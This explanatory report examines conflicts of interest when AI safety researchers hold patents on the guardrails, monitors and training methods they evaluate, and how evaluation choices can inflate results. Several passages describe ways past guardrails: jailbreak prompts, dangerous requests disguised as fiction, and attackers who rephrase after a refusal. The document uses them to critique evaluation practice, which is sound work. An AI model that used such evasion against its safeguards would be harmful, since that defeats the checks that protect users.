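# Conflicts of interest when AI safety researchers hold patents on the systems they study

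## What a patent gives a safety researcher, and when that is a conflict

Some researchers who develop or test AI safety methods are also inventors on patents that cover those methods. A safety method is a technique meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, such as a guardrail (a filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers), a watermark that marks text or images as machine-made, a monitor that checks what a model is doing, or a training procedure. Companies, regulators and other researchers rely on published tests to decide which methods to trust. The person who runs the test may also have a patent stake, meaning anything they could gain through inventorship, ownership or a share of royalties. A good result can then bring that person money or standing.

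A safety researcher who holds a patent on the system they study has a conflict of interest in the ordinary professional sense. Having one is not misconduct, and patents are a normal way of bringing research into use. Little research deals directly with patents in AI safety, so most of the concepts come from medicine, where doctors, journals and universities have argued over ties to industry for decades.

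### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter in a 2009 report by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine. The chapter defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. For a researcher, the primary interest is accurate findings. Secondary interests include income, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or students. Most are legitimate, and the committee objects to them only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

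The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. An inventor who scrupulously tests a patented guardrail and reports that it failed had a conflict of interest throughout. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the main reporting standard for randomised medical trials, uses the same definition and adds that the term does not indicate wrongdoing. UNM Health Sciences Center, a university medical centre in New Mexico, treats a finding of conflict as a judgement about the situation, not the person's ethics. For the same reason, the 2009 committee disliked the common contrast between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts, which implies that a conflict becomes real only once somebody has given in to it.

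Researchers told they have a conflict often reply that people should judge their results and ignore their finances. The committee had two main answers. Many people who depend on a finding cannot judge it, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many research decisions are also close calls, with good reasons on each side, so an expert reviewing them later may find nothing to object to. The researchers' argument is stronger in AI than in medicine, because they can publish code and a model for others to run, which nobody can do with a clinical trial. But outsiders can run the system only if the researcher releases it, and rerunning a published test repeats the choices made in designing it.

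### What a patent confers

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention, and to get one the applicant must publicly disclose technical information about the invention, as explained in *Frequently Asked Questions* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. In the United States, the owner can exclude others from making, using, selling or importing the invention, according to *What is a Patent*, a US government guide. A patent normally lasts twenty years from filing and applies only in the territory for which it was granted. The owner may sell it or let someone else use the invention under a license, usually in return for a royalty.

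Patent examiners mainly check whether an invention is new and not obvious. They do not measure how well it works compared with alternatives, so a granted patent on a guardrail is not evidence that the guardrail stops attacks.

A patent's reach depends on its claims, the numbered statements that, in the words of WIPO's *How to Protect Inventions through Patents*, define "the scope of patent protection sought". Suppose a claim describes a method in which a second model scores each user's request for danger, the system compares the score with a threshold, and it withholds an answer when the score is too high. A competitor whose product performs all three steps needs a licence. A competitor whose product screens only the finished answer, and never scores the request, probably does not. The wording matters just as much to readers of safety papers, because this patent gives its inventors a stake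 in a study of request scoring but almost none in a study of watermarks.

A pending patent application may take years to be granted, the examiner may insist on narrower claims, and some applications never succeed. "Patent pending" gives the applicant no enforceable rights before the grant, as the law firm Day Pitney's newsletter *Patently Enabled January 2026* (2026) explains, although the label may deter competitors and in some cases the applicant can later claim royalties for the period after publication. A pending application can still create a conflict, because a favourable study that appears during those years can attract the investors and licensees who make the eventual patent valuable. Hopewell and colleagues accordingly count pending patents, as well as granted ones, among the financial ties that authors should report.

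The inventor named on a patent is often not the owner, who holds the legal rights. For US applications filed since 16 September 2012, the US Patent and Trademark Office presumes that the original applicant, which can be a company, is the owner. For earlier applications, ownership began with the inventors. A written assignment can transfer ownership in either case. Being named as an inventor therefore shows that a researcher helped devise the invention, but not that he or she will make money from it.

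### Four ownership arrangements

In the most common corporate arrangement, an employee invents a method and the employer owns the patent, usually because the employment contract assigns it. The employer can then charge for licences, stop rivals from using the method or save the patent for use in a dispute. The employee may receive a bonus for the filing and can list the patent on a CV, but seldom receives a share of the royalties. The employee's conflict of interest comes mostly from the employer's influence, since managers set pay and promotion and would rather hear that the method works.

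A university typically owns the patent on a researcher's invention, licenses it to a company and gives the inventor part of the income. The researcher gains directly, and gains more as the method is used more. The university also gains, which is awkward because it would normally review the researcher's conflict. The 2009 committee recognized the general problem and asked institutional leaders to set up procedures for their institutions' own conflicts.

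A founder may own the patent personally or through a company they control. Licence fees, consulting work, investment and the eventual sale price of the business can all depend on the method's reputation for safety, and the money does not pass through an employer or technology-transfer office before reaching the founder. The founder may also decide what research the company does and how it describes the results.

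A conflict of interest is least obvious when the inventor assigns the patent to a foundation and sits on its board. Any royalties go to the foundation, which may license the method free of charge, so the inventor can truthfully report receiving none. But the inventor may still have a say in who gets a licence and on what terms, may draw a salary or grants from the foundation, and gains standing if the method becomes a standard. How much of this applies depends on the foundation's rules.

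These arrangements can overlap. A professor with a royalty share may also found the start-up that licenses the patent, which gives the professor two stakes in the same result.

### Craig Kaplan and iQ Company

Craig Kaplan's case illustrates the founder's position, and most of its facts are public. Kaplan is an AI researcher and entrepreneur with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University. He founded the consulting firm iQ Company in 1993 and, according to its *About iQ*, is its chief executive. In early 2025 the company's *AI & AGI Patents Pending* listed ten pending international applications on artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) and superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at any cognitive task). Their status may have changed since. The titles include "Ethical and Safe Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" and "System and Methods for Safe Alignment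 of SuperIntelligence", and one application concerns online advertising. The company also listed seventeen older patents granted between 1994 and 2020, many of them on forecasting systems and online message boards.

The ten applications use the Patent Cooperation Treaty. According to the guide *Protecting your Inventions Abroad* (2026), the treaty has 159 member states and lets an applicant seek protection in many countries through one filing. This does not produce a worldwide patent, because each national or regional office decides whether to grant its own. Press coverage can obscure whether a patent has been granted. Coin Insider's *New Patent for Personalised SuperIntelligence (PSI) Ensures Safer AI Development* announced a new patent, but the company's own list showed it as pending. The article also reports that the filing was in the company's name and credits Kaplan and David Guerra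 with creating the system.

Kaplan publishes and speaks on the same subject. iQ Company's *Research* lists "Designing Safe SuperIntelligence", a 2025 conference paper, and its *Videos* include a 2025 keynote on safe superintelligence. Kaplan makes the commercial case most fully in a white paper, *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence* (2024), which proposes a network in which many AI agents and people solve problems together under shared, explicit rules. Kaplan accepts that individual agents may remain opaque as long as people can inspect what the network as a whole is doing. Kaplan compares one rival approach, training a model on human ratings of its answers, to a game of "Whack-a-Mole", and calls iQ's design the fastest, safest and most profitable path to superintelligence. The paper refers readers to abstracts of more than 1,800 pages of patent-pending inventions and design disclosures.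 Kaplan bases the safety claim on the design's features and reports no experiment comparing the design with its rivals, but concedes that the system's values might change as it evolves.

iQ Company's *Terms & Conditions* give anyone a royalty-free right to use the patented designs, but the company may revoke that right if it believes someone is building unsafe systems or if its policies change. iQ Company's *Consulting* describes the basic designs as free and offers paid consulting to selected organisations. Under these terms, the company can earn money from consulting and from the partners it has sought to implement the designs, rather than from licence fees, and it keeps control over who may use them.

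By the 2009 definition, this is a conflict of interest. The primary interest is correctly determining which design is safest, the secondary interest is the business of a company that sells advice on one of the designs, and Kaplan has both. Nothing in the record indicates that the business shaped the argument, and Kaplan has been open about the patents and the hoped-for profits. Someone who sincerely believed in the design might well patent it to keep it from reckless users, and the terms reserve the power to do that. The conflict is still a reason to give less weight to the claim that the design is "safest" until someone without a stake has tested it.

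### Salary, equity and reputation

Patents are only one way a researcher may gain financially, and a declaration that doesn't separate them from other interests is hard to interpret. Hopewell and colleagues list salary support, stock or options, and patents as separate kinds of financial tie. A researcher is generally paid a salary whether or not one particular method works. The value of equity, meaning shares or share options, depends on the whole company, so if a researcher's patented monitor failed at a large AI developer, the share price might barely change. The value of a patent stake depends on a single method, and the stake can outlast the job, since a university inventor who leaves may continue to receive royalties.

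Reputation is harder to separate from the patent. Anyone who has spent three years on a training procedure wants it to succeed, with or without a patent, and Hopewell and colleagues note a continuing debate over where a non-financial conflict ends and a reasonable point of view begins. The National Academies' committee defended the usual focus on money because money is easier to measure and so easier to regulate fairly, not because it thought money more corrupting than ambition. To isolate the interest a patent creates, one can ask what the researcher would lose if it lapsed tomorrow. Interests that would remain, such as the researcher's job, shares and reputation, are separate from the patent.

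### Researchers who build what they test

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, points out that AI scientists build the artefacts they study instead of finding them in nature. This difference from most sciences sharpens the problem. In the typical project the thesis describes, researchers train a model with some change of their own, test it on a set of standard tasks, compare it with similar models and write up the result. The people who invent a technique are thus usually the first to test it, whether or not they patent it. Patents fit easily into this routine, because a researcher can publish a technique and also apply for a patent on it. Industry laboratories sometimes do this, although Shevlane found that the practice was not widespread.

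Anyone testing a safety method also has to decide what "safe" means. They must choose the threat, such as a curious teenager or a skilled attacker with a month to work, then the test cases, then the score that counts as success. Suppose a hypothetical guardrail blocks 98% of blunt requests for dangerous information but only 60% of requests disguised as fiction. It blocks 94% of a test set with nine blunt requests for every disguised one, but 79% of an even mix. If the pass mark is 90%, it passes the first test and fails the second. Both test sets are easy to defend, since the first resembles everyday traffic and the second resembles a determined attacker's requests, so an inventor with a royalty share could choose the first in good faith.

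The 2009 committee would call this discretion, one of three factors it thought made undue influence more likely. The others are the value of the secondary interest, which for a patent can range from nothing to a fortune, and the length and closeness of the relationship, which for a patent may last twenty years. Lead investigators in clinical trials also have wide discretion, for instance over who enters the trial and which statistics to use. But a trial meant to win approval for a drug usually has an independent body overseeing the investigator. A paper on a new guardrail ordinarily has peer reviewers, who see the results after the inventor has made the choices. The committee observed that standard methods leave less room for influence. Safety testing has fewer such methods than drug testing does.

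Inventors can still help study their own inventions. The committee gave the example of a scientist with a patent on a promising discovery. A medical centre might let that scientist help design an early trial because nobody else knew how to administer the treatment safely. The committee thought such cases should be exceptional, but they are closer to the norm in AI safety, where the builder is nearly always the first tester. The available remedies are to disclose the stake, change the funding and ownership terms that create it, give independent people the decisive parts of the study, and commission an external audit.

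## Finding the patent and estimating what a result is worth to its holder

Disclosing or reducing a patent stake requires knowing that the patent exists and what it covers. A journal editor, a university's conflicts officer or a sceptical reader can learn much of this from public records. They first search for the names of the researchers and their employers, then trace related patents and changes of owner, and then compare the claims with the system in the study. If the claims cover the system, a short calculation gives a rough estimate of how much money depends on the result.

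### Searching for names and owners

Searching by inventor in Google Patents or the patent offices' own databases is the best first step, because an inventor's name stays on a patent after its ownership changes. The next step is to search by owner, which databases often call the "assignee", using the names of the researcher's present and past employers, their university, and any company they founded.

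Names in patent records are inconsistent. One database lists the owner of IBM's *Detecting adversarial attacks through decoy training* (2022), a patent on spotting inputs that someone has altered to fool a neural network, as "INT BUSINESS MASCH CORP", so a search for "IBM" might miss it. Vodafone applied for a patent on a guardrail under the name Vodafone Group Services Limited. A search for a researcher with a common name also returns other people's patents, which the searcher has to rule out using co-inventors, employers and dates.

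Searching by subject is less reliable. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, has applied to patent a guardrail under the title "Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Output Obfuscation", which contains neither "safety" nor "guardrail". Subject searches are mainly useful for finding patents held by companies the searcher did not know about.

In the United States, a document number ending in A1 usually marks a published application, and one ending in B1 or B2 a granted patent. The A1 document stays in the databases whatever happens to the application, so the searcher also needs to look up the application's current status.

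### Patent families and changes of ownership

Databases group applications filed in different countries for the same invention into a patent family. Vodafone filed its guardrail application in Europe on 4 November 2024 and in the US in October 2025. The patent database Goveda lists a European publication with nearly identical claims. The inventors therefore still have a stake if one country rejects the application.

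Related filings in the same country can cover different things. IPAuthor's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Output Obfuscation*, a record of how the US patent office examined HiddenLayer's application, compares the application's claims with those of an earlier granted patent. Both describe a system that detects a malicious prompt and has a second model rewrite the first model's answer. The granted claims also require the system to block the network or device address of some requesters. The pending claims omit that step, but most of them add a proxy, a server between the user and the model. The granted patent therefore does not cover a system that rewrites answers behind a proxy but blocks nobody, while the pending application may. Someone who checked only the granted patent would wrongly conclude that its holder had no stake in such a system.

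Ownership needs a separate check. *Patents Assignments*, a guide from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), points to a free database of recorded transfers going back to 1980. It can be searched by patent number, publication number or the name of either party, but it excludes data from pending patents. Owners record transfers voluntarily (USPTO, 2015), so a missing entry does not prove that the original owner still holds the rights. A recorded transfer is not conclusive either, because USPTO does not rule on whether the document is valid.

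These official records are tedious to use, and several firms publish summaries of companies' patents. Relying on those summaries is risky, as Anthropic's portfolio shows. GreyB, a patent research firm, counts 39 Anthropic patents, while Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counts 61. Both figures include pending applications, and both firms report 18 patent families, so they seem to disagree more about which documents to count than about the number of inventions. Five of GreyB's entries, from four countries, have nearly the same title.

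Lumenci includes nine abandoned or withdrawn applications, while GreyB describes all 39 of its entries as active. This explains less than half of the gap between their totals. Lumenci also lists 23 documents from China, Britain and Japan, and GreyB lists none from those countries. GreyB lists more documents from the United States, with 30 to Lumenci's 23.

According to Lumenci, Anthropic acquired 60 of the 61 patents from others. That would explain why GreyB dates 22 of the filings to between 2017 and 2020, before Anthropic was founded in 2021. GreyB wrongly reads the 2020 peak as a sign of "a strong push in innovation". The inventors named on an acquired patent may never have worked for the company that now owns it, so a reader who treats either count as a record of Anthropic's own research could assign patent stakes to the wrong people.

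GreyB and Lumenci both list IBM's decoy patent under Anthropic, but the database that gives its four inventors still lists IBM as the owner. A sale would explain the discrepancy, and readers can look for one in the official transfer database. Who owns the patent matters to anyone reading a study of decoy training by either company.

### Why recent filings are missing

Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after filing. Under the US statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *35 USC 122*, the period runs from the earliest filing date the applicant relies on. Vodafone first filed on 4 November 2024, and its US application became public about 18 months later, on 7 May 2026. If one of the inventors had published a test of the guardrail in 2025, a reader who searched the patent databases would not have found the application. A search in early December 2026 can likewise miss anything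 first filed after about the beginning of June 2025, and many of the safety methods that people most want to check are newer than that.

Some filings stay hidden for longer. Under the rules in USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, applicants can ask the US office not to publish an application if they certify that they have not filed and will not file one for the same invention abroad. The public then sees the invention only if the office grants the patent. According to an official notice on govinfo, the office also does not publish provisional applications, which are preliminary filings that secure an early date.

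Other patents appear early, because a patent becomes public when the office grants it. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, a 2024 post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, found that OpenAI had obtained some US patents within nine or ten months of filing.

An empty search is therefore weak evidence that no one has applied for a patent on a new method. The searcher can ask the researchers whether they or their employer have filed or plan to, and can repeat the search after 18 months.

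### Comparing the claims with the system

A method infringes a claim only if it has every feature in that claim, as IPKat notes. The searcher therefore breaks the claim into its elements and looks for each one in the system the researchers tested, which may differ from the version a company sells.

Vodafone's guardrail patent application, *Language Model Safety Control Method* (Ciurea, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026), claims a "protection model" that screens prompts before they reach a language model. *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in India, describes a similar filter against prompts that try to trick a model into misbehaving. This filter represents each text by its words, giving more weight to distinctive ones (a technique called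 TF-IDF), and a simple classifier then sorts the texts. It was right on 93.4% of test cases not used in training. No name appears on both documents, and nothing suggests that the Birla group has a stake in Vodafone's application. The similarity would matter if one of Vodafone's inventors tested or reviewed a filter of this kind.

| Element of Vodafone's claim 1 | Filter of Rao and colleagues | Match |
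|---|---|---|
| A protection model receives a prompt meant for a language model | A filter screens text sent to a system built on a language model | Yes |
| It uses training data to sort the prompt into a class, such as "violate" or "permit" | A trained classifier separates attacks from harmless text | Yes |
| The training data include prompts that make the protected model break its use policy | The classifier learns from examples of attacks | Only if some of those attacks work on the protected model |
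| The system keeps a "violate" prompt from reaching the model | The filter reduces the number of attacks that get through | Yes, if it blocks prompts and does not merely flag them |

The main uncertainty is the training data. Collections of attack prompts often include failed attempts, and a prompt that defeats one model may fail against another. Someone judging a conflict of interest usually does not need to resolve this, though a court might. If a company selling the filter might reasonably pay for a licence to avoid a dispute, Vodafone has a stake in how well the filter performs.

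Rao and colleagues' filter appears to fall outside claims 3 and 7 of the application, although a keyword search would mark claim 7 as a strong match because it names TF-IDF, which they also use. Claim 7 builds on claim 3, which requires the system to find the stored example most similar to the new prompt and measure the distance between them. The filter uses a different kind of classifier, a linear support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups of examples.

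This could matter during examination. If the examiner found claim 1 too broad, Vodafone might have to add the nearest-example step to it, and the claim would no longer cover filters like the one in the paper. Examiners make the same kind of comparison with older documents. In another case recorded by IPAuthor, an examiner rejected claims on a filter that compares a user's phrase with known harmful phrases and their paraphrases, because an earlier application by someone named Hayes already described the steps.

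A safety term in a claim can also make a patent seem more relevant to a study than it is. One of OpenAI's granted claims, which IPKat reprints, includes a step of "aligning the language model", but it also requires the system to generate text, take new instructions from the user and edit the text accordingly. A study of only an alignment training procedure would leave out most of those steps, so the patent would give its holder little direct interest in the study's outcome.

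### Estimating the stake

If the claims do cover the system, the next question is how much the holder would gain from a favourable result. The total value of the patent is the wrong figure, because some of that value would exist whatever the study found. The relevant amount is the difference between what the holder can expect after a good result and after a bad one:

D = g × s × r × B × (p1 − p0)

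Here D is the expected difference in the inventor's income, and g is the chance that the patent office grants the patent with claims that still cover the method. s is the inventor's share of the royalties, r is the royalty rate, and B is the total revenue on which a licensee would pay royalties. p1 and p0 are the chances that someone takes a licence after a good result and after a bad one.

In an invented example, a university researcher has a pending patent application on a monitor that watches for dangerous behaviour by AI agents. The patent has a 0.6 chance of being granted, and the researcher receives one third of any royalties. A licensee would pay a 2% royalty on $20 million of revenue. The chance of a licence is 0.30 after a good result and 0.05 after a bad one.

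The royalties would come to $400,000, of which the researcher's third is about $133,000. The chance of receiving it is 0.6 × 0.30, or 18%, after a good result and 3% after a bad one. The researcher's expected income is $24,000 after a good result and $4,000 after a bad one, so D is $20,000. A founder who owned the patent outright would have an s of 1 and a D of $60,000.

Equity can be compared with royalties on the same basis. If a researcher holds 1% of a company worth $50 million, and the result would change the company's value by 10%, the result is worth $50,000 to the researcher. This is more than the university inventor's expected gain from royalties and slightly less than the founder's. If the company owns the patent, the equity and royalty amounts should not simply be added, because the value of the shares already includes the royalties the company expects.

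Most of the inputs are guesses, some better than others. A university's published policy may give s. For g, the examiner's record is a starting point. IPAuthor reports that the examiner handling HiddenLayer's application had allowed 275 of 362 completed cases, or 76%. The same examiner rejected all 22 claims in the application at the first review, partly because they were too close to the earlier patent and partly because they amounted to an abstract idea. Applicants often respond to a first rejection by narrowing their claims, so they are more likely to get some patent than one that covers the system in the study.

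Summary statistics can be worse than no information. GreyB gives Anthropic a US grant rate of 18.18%, but bases it on two grants from twelve applications, which is 16.7%. Either figure would be a poor estimate of g, since both count pending applications as failures.

Licence terms are usually confidential, so r and B are harder to estimate. B should include only revenue on which the licensee would owe royalties, which for a guardrail might be the price of the filter and not of the whole chatbot. It makes sense to calculate D for both a low and a high value of B. In the invented example, revenue of $2 million gives a stake of $2,000, and revenue of $200 million gives $200,000. This range is too wide for fine distinctions, but it can separate a trivial stake from one that would matter to most researchers. D is an expected gain, so it is not directly comparable with the money thresholds in disclosure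 rules, which mostly concern payments and holdings.

The difference between p1 and p0 deserves the most attention because it connects the money to the study. Even a valuable patent gives its holder almost no stake in a minor test that no buyer will read. If a company has already signed a licence, p1 and p0 are equal and D is zero, but a bad result could still reduce sales, so the formula needs adjusting. If a bad result cut the revenue in the example from $20 million to $10 million, the researcher would lose an expected $40,000.

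### What the formula leaves out

If an employee receives no royalties, s is zero and so is D, however much a good result would help the employee's reputation and career. The formula also leaves out priority, the recognition for having had an idea first. A patent application gives the inventor a dated, public record of the idea, and an early date can block a competitor's patent, as Hayes's application did. The test result does not change the date, but being first is worth much more if the method works.

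Companies also use patents as bargaining power. A firm sued for infringement can threaten to countersue or offer its own patents as part of a settlement. AI developers have reason to want this protection. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) reports that a company called Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over five AI patents in September 2026. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that a Texas technology company sued Anthropic in November over patents on attention, a central mechanism in language models. IPKat suggested that OpenAI might want its own patents quickly to enforce them or use them in licensing negotiations, though OpenAI has since pledged to use them only defensively. A patent on a widely used safety method would help its holder bargain even if it never earned a royalty. It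 would be worth less against an opponent with no products that could infringe it.

A founder may gain more from selling the company than from licensing its patents. For example, if a founder owned 40% of a start-up and a good result added $10 million to its sale price, the founder would gain $4 million, far more than the calculated royalties. But patents do not always pass to the buyer. When Anthropic hired the team from the start-up Humanloop in 2025, the deal excluded the company's intellectual property, according to Lumenci.

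The largest omission is a rule or technical standard that makes the method compulsory. Normally a developer who dislikes the price of a licence can use another safety method or none. If a regulator required the patented method, every developer in that market would need a licence. Both the chance of a licence and the revenue it covers would rise sharply, so a result that makes such a rule even slightly more likely can add more value than everything else in the calculation. Suppose the rule would raise the licensed revenue in the university example to $1 billion and make a licence certain if the patent is granted. If a good result increased the chance of the rule from 1% to 5%, it would add nearly $160,000 to the researcher's original $20,000.

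A standard may raise the value of a patent by less than this. Many standards bodies ask patent owners to promise licences on reasonable terms, which limits the royalty rate, although a low rate on a whole market can still be worth more than a high rate on a few customers. The patent's value also depends on how the standard is worded. A rule that requires developers to screen prompts before they reach the model would favour the owner of a patent like the one Vodafone has applied for, whereas a rule that sets a maximum rate of dangerous answers would let developers choose another method, such as screening the model's output. Vodafone argues against output screening in its application because it delays responses and wastes the computing power used to produce the blocked ones. That may well be a sound engineering argument, but a patent holder who made it to a regulator would have a financial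 interest in persuading them.

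## How a stake in the method can change the findings

A patent stake damages the evidence only if it affects what the researcher does or reports. This doesn't require fraud, because a researcher who hopes for a good result may, without noticing, make many defensible choices that favour the method. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "design bias". The paper is about technology companies that study their own products, mainly social media, but an inventor who tests a patented safety method faces the same kinds of decision.

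### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a university researcher has a pending patent application on a guardrail and tests it for publication. The researcher first chooses which threat to test. The guardrail scores better on a test of mostly blunt requests than on a test of disguised ones, and the paper may never mention the threat the researcher left out.

The result also depends on what the guardrail is compared with. A list of forbidden words is easy to beat. A rival guardrail is a harder test, but only if someone tunes it with equal care. For example, the researcher's filter might block 85% of the attacks in a test after months of tuning, while a rival blocks 78% with its default settings and would block 86% after a week of tuning. A paper that uses the default settings can truthfully report a seven-point lead. The lead could also come from stricter filtering, which blocks more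 attacks but also more harmless requests, so a fair comparison holds the rate of false alarms equal.

Part of the 85% may be luck. Suppose the researcher tested 20 versions of the filter on the same 200 attack prompts and kept the best. Suppose also that every version would block 80% of attacks in the long run. If chance affected each version separately, the best of the 20 would score about 85% on average. Real versions resemble one another, so the gain would be smaller, but the published score would still be too high. On held-out prompts, which played no part in the choice, the filter would score about 80%.

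Whether 85% is good enough depends on the pass mark. The guardrail has failed if the researcher committed to 90% in advance. Without that commitment, the researcher can call 85% a success because an older filter managed only 70%. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a case of shifting standards in research on Meta's platforms. In one internal study of well-being, a benefit counted as significant if luck alone would produce such a result less than 10% of the time. Later studies of possible harm to elections, which Meta ran with academics, used a stricter rule that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. Under that rule, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform did not count as significant, though it would have passed the test used for benefits. The stricter rule is good practice, but the two standards together make benefits easier to find than harms.

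The researcher also decides when to stop testing. Suppose the guardrail and its rival are equally good, and the researcher compares them after every 200 prompts, stopping as soon as the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. A single comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't real, but making up to five comparisons raises that chance to about 14%.

The researcher then rereads the 30 attacks, out of 200, that got through and decides, perhaps correctly, that 12 were not dangerous requests. With those removed, the guardrail has blocked 170 of 188 attacks, or 90.4%, and passes. But nobody has reread the 170 prompts it blocked. If two in five of those were also harmless, removing them would bring the score back to the original 85%.

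A guardrail's measured success rate also depends on what counts as one failure. An attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase the request. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of success, someone who tries ten times will get through about 80% of the time, so the same guardrail stops 85% of attempts but only about 20% of persistent attackers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticise a similar choice in a study by Twitter (now X) of fact-checking notes. The study measured how much a note reduced engagement with a post, but only after the note appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened.

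### Ten benchmarks and one success

Finally, the researcher chooses which results to publish. Suppose the method has no real advantage over its rival, and the researcher tries it on ten independent benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases. Each has a 5% chance of showing an advantage by luck. The chance that a given benchmark correctly shows none is 0.95, and the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one false success is therefore

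1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. A paper that reports only the successful benchmark can be accurate in every line and still mislead. If it reported all ten, readers would see one success and nine failures and could draw their own conclusions. Requiring each benchmark to meet a 0.5% error rate would also bring the overall chance back to about 5%. Real benchmarks often share prompts or types of attack, which usually lowers the 40%, whereas trying several versions of the method on each benchmark raises it.

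Outsiders can rarely tell how many attempts came before a published success. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several important accounts. Hate speech was falling on all platforms at the time, after a peak during the protests of 2020, so almost any measure might have seemed to work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook research on measures that had failed, and they suspect this was just the first success, but they cannot confirm it without the company's records. Readers of a paper on a patented guardrail are in the same position if the inventor or the patent owner decides which tests to release.

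### Financial ties in drug trials

A single paper seldom shows whether a stake influenced it, but researchers can compare the success rates of many studies with and without financial ties. Most of these comparisons come from medicine. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) examined a random sample of 195 drug trials, described in 190 papers that leading clinical journals published in 2013. The study looked for ties between each drug's manufacturer and the trial's first and last authors, who were treated as the principal investigators. Ties included patents related to the work, consulting fees, speaking fees, employment and shares. A trial counted as positive if it supported its main hypothesis about the drug's effectiveness.

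| Principal investigators | Positive trials | Negative trials | Odds of a positive trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one had a financial tie | 103 | 29 | 3.55 |
| None had a financial tie | 33 | 30 | 1.10 |

The odds are the number of positive trials divided by the number of negative ones. Dividing the odds for investigators with ties (3.55) by the odds for the others (1.10) gives an odds ratio of 3.23, where 1 would mean no association. Trials by investigators with ties were positive 78% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so they were not three times as likely to be positive.

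Companies often fund trials by people they already pay, so the ties might merely reflect who funded the trial. In *The ties that bind*, an editorial on the study, Lundh and Bero (2017) give this as one reason earlier research on investigators' ties had conflicting results. But when Ahn and colleagues adjusted for funding, the odds ratio rose slightly, to 3.57. The 95% confidence interval was 1.7 to 7.7, so the association could be modest or very strong. Adjusting for other features of the trials, such as their size and what they compared the drug with, gave an odds ratio of 3.37.

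The study is much less informative about patents. Only 20 of the 397 investigators (5%) had a patent related to the drug. The odds ratio of 3.57 combines all the ties, and the article's text gives no separate figure for patents. The evidence is also weak for trials without industry funding, which are the closest match to a university inventor working without a sponsor. In those trials, the odds ratio for ties that investigators had declared was 2.53, with an interval from 0.42 to 15, which is compatible with either no association or a very large one.

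The evidence on company funding suggests that control of a study affects its findings. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 75 methodological studies in which industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other research. The measured effects of treatments differed less. In another review they cite, industry-funded trials exaggerated effects by 5% on average, which could easily be chance. The exaggeration was 12%, with an interval from 3% to 19%, where the funder was likely to have influenced the design, conduct, analysis or reporting, all of which an inventor controls when testing a guardrail alone.

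### Developers who test their own products

Studies of developers who evaluate their own products are a closer parallel than studies of consultants, though most concern education, parenting and surgery. *Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of education research. Evaluations that a programme's developer carried out or paid for reported much larger benefits than independent ones. Even among evaluations of the same programme, where differences in programme quality could not explain the gap, the developers' results were 1.7 times as large, according to the team's summary, *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*. The team found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. A researcher with a government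 or foundation grant usually has to report to the funder whatever the results, while a developer can choose not to release them.

Other reviews are less clear. *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion* combined 206 results from 52 trials, and independent evaluators found the smallest average effect, which was too small to distinguish from zero. *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program* cites a comparison by Eisner and Humphreys. Family programmes also seemed more effective there when the evaluators probably had a conflict of interest, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Have parenting programs for disruptive child behavior become less effective?* found no link between effect size and whether the developer had run the trial. It did find smaller effects when researchers registered their plans in advance or gave the comparison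 group an active alternative. For parenting programmes, the design of the trial therefore seems to have mattered more than who ran it.

National registers record how often surgeons have to replace artificial joints, which gives research on these implants an outside check that few fields have. In *Similar revision rates in clinical studies and arthroplasty registers*, Hauer, Bernhardt and colleagues (2020) compared 13 groups of partial knee replacement patients from studies linked to an implant's designer or manufacturer with 35 groups from independent studies. An estimated 10.0% of patients in the linked studies and 11.1% in the independent ones needed further surgery within ten years. Hauer and colleagues concluded there was no bias, but they counted a difference as significant only if one rate was at least three times the other.

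That rule would have missed most biases worth worrying about, and even one of the findings that prompted the study. Labek and colleagues had reported that the team behind the Oxford knee implant published revision rates 2.7 times lower than independent studies did, and 4.4 times lower than the registers. Hauer and colleagues found the opposite for that implant, with somewhat more revisions in studies linked to the company. They had used more recent papers and counted any study with such links, whereas Labek's group had looked only at the inventors' own team. Surgeons who invent an implant may also be unusually good at fitting it, so their low revision rate could be real but still a poor guide to other surgeons' results.

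### Industry ties in AI research

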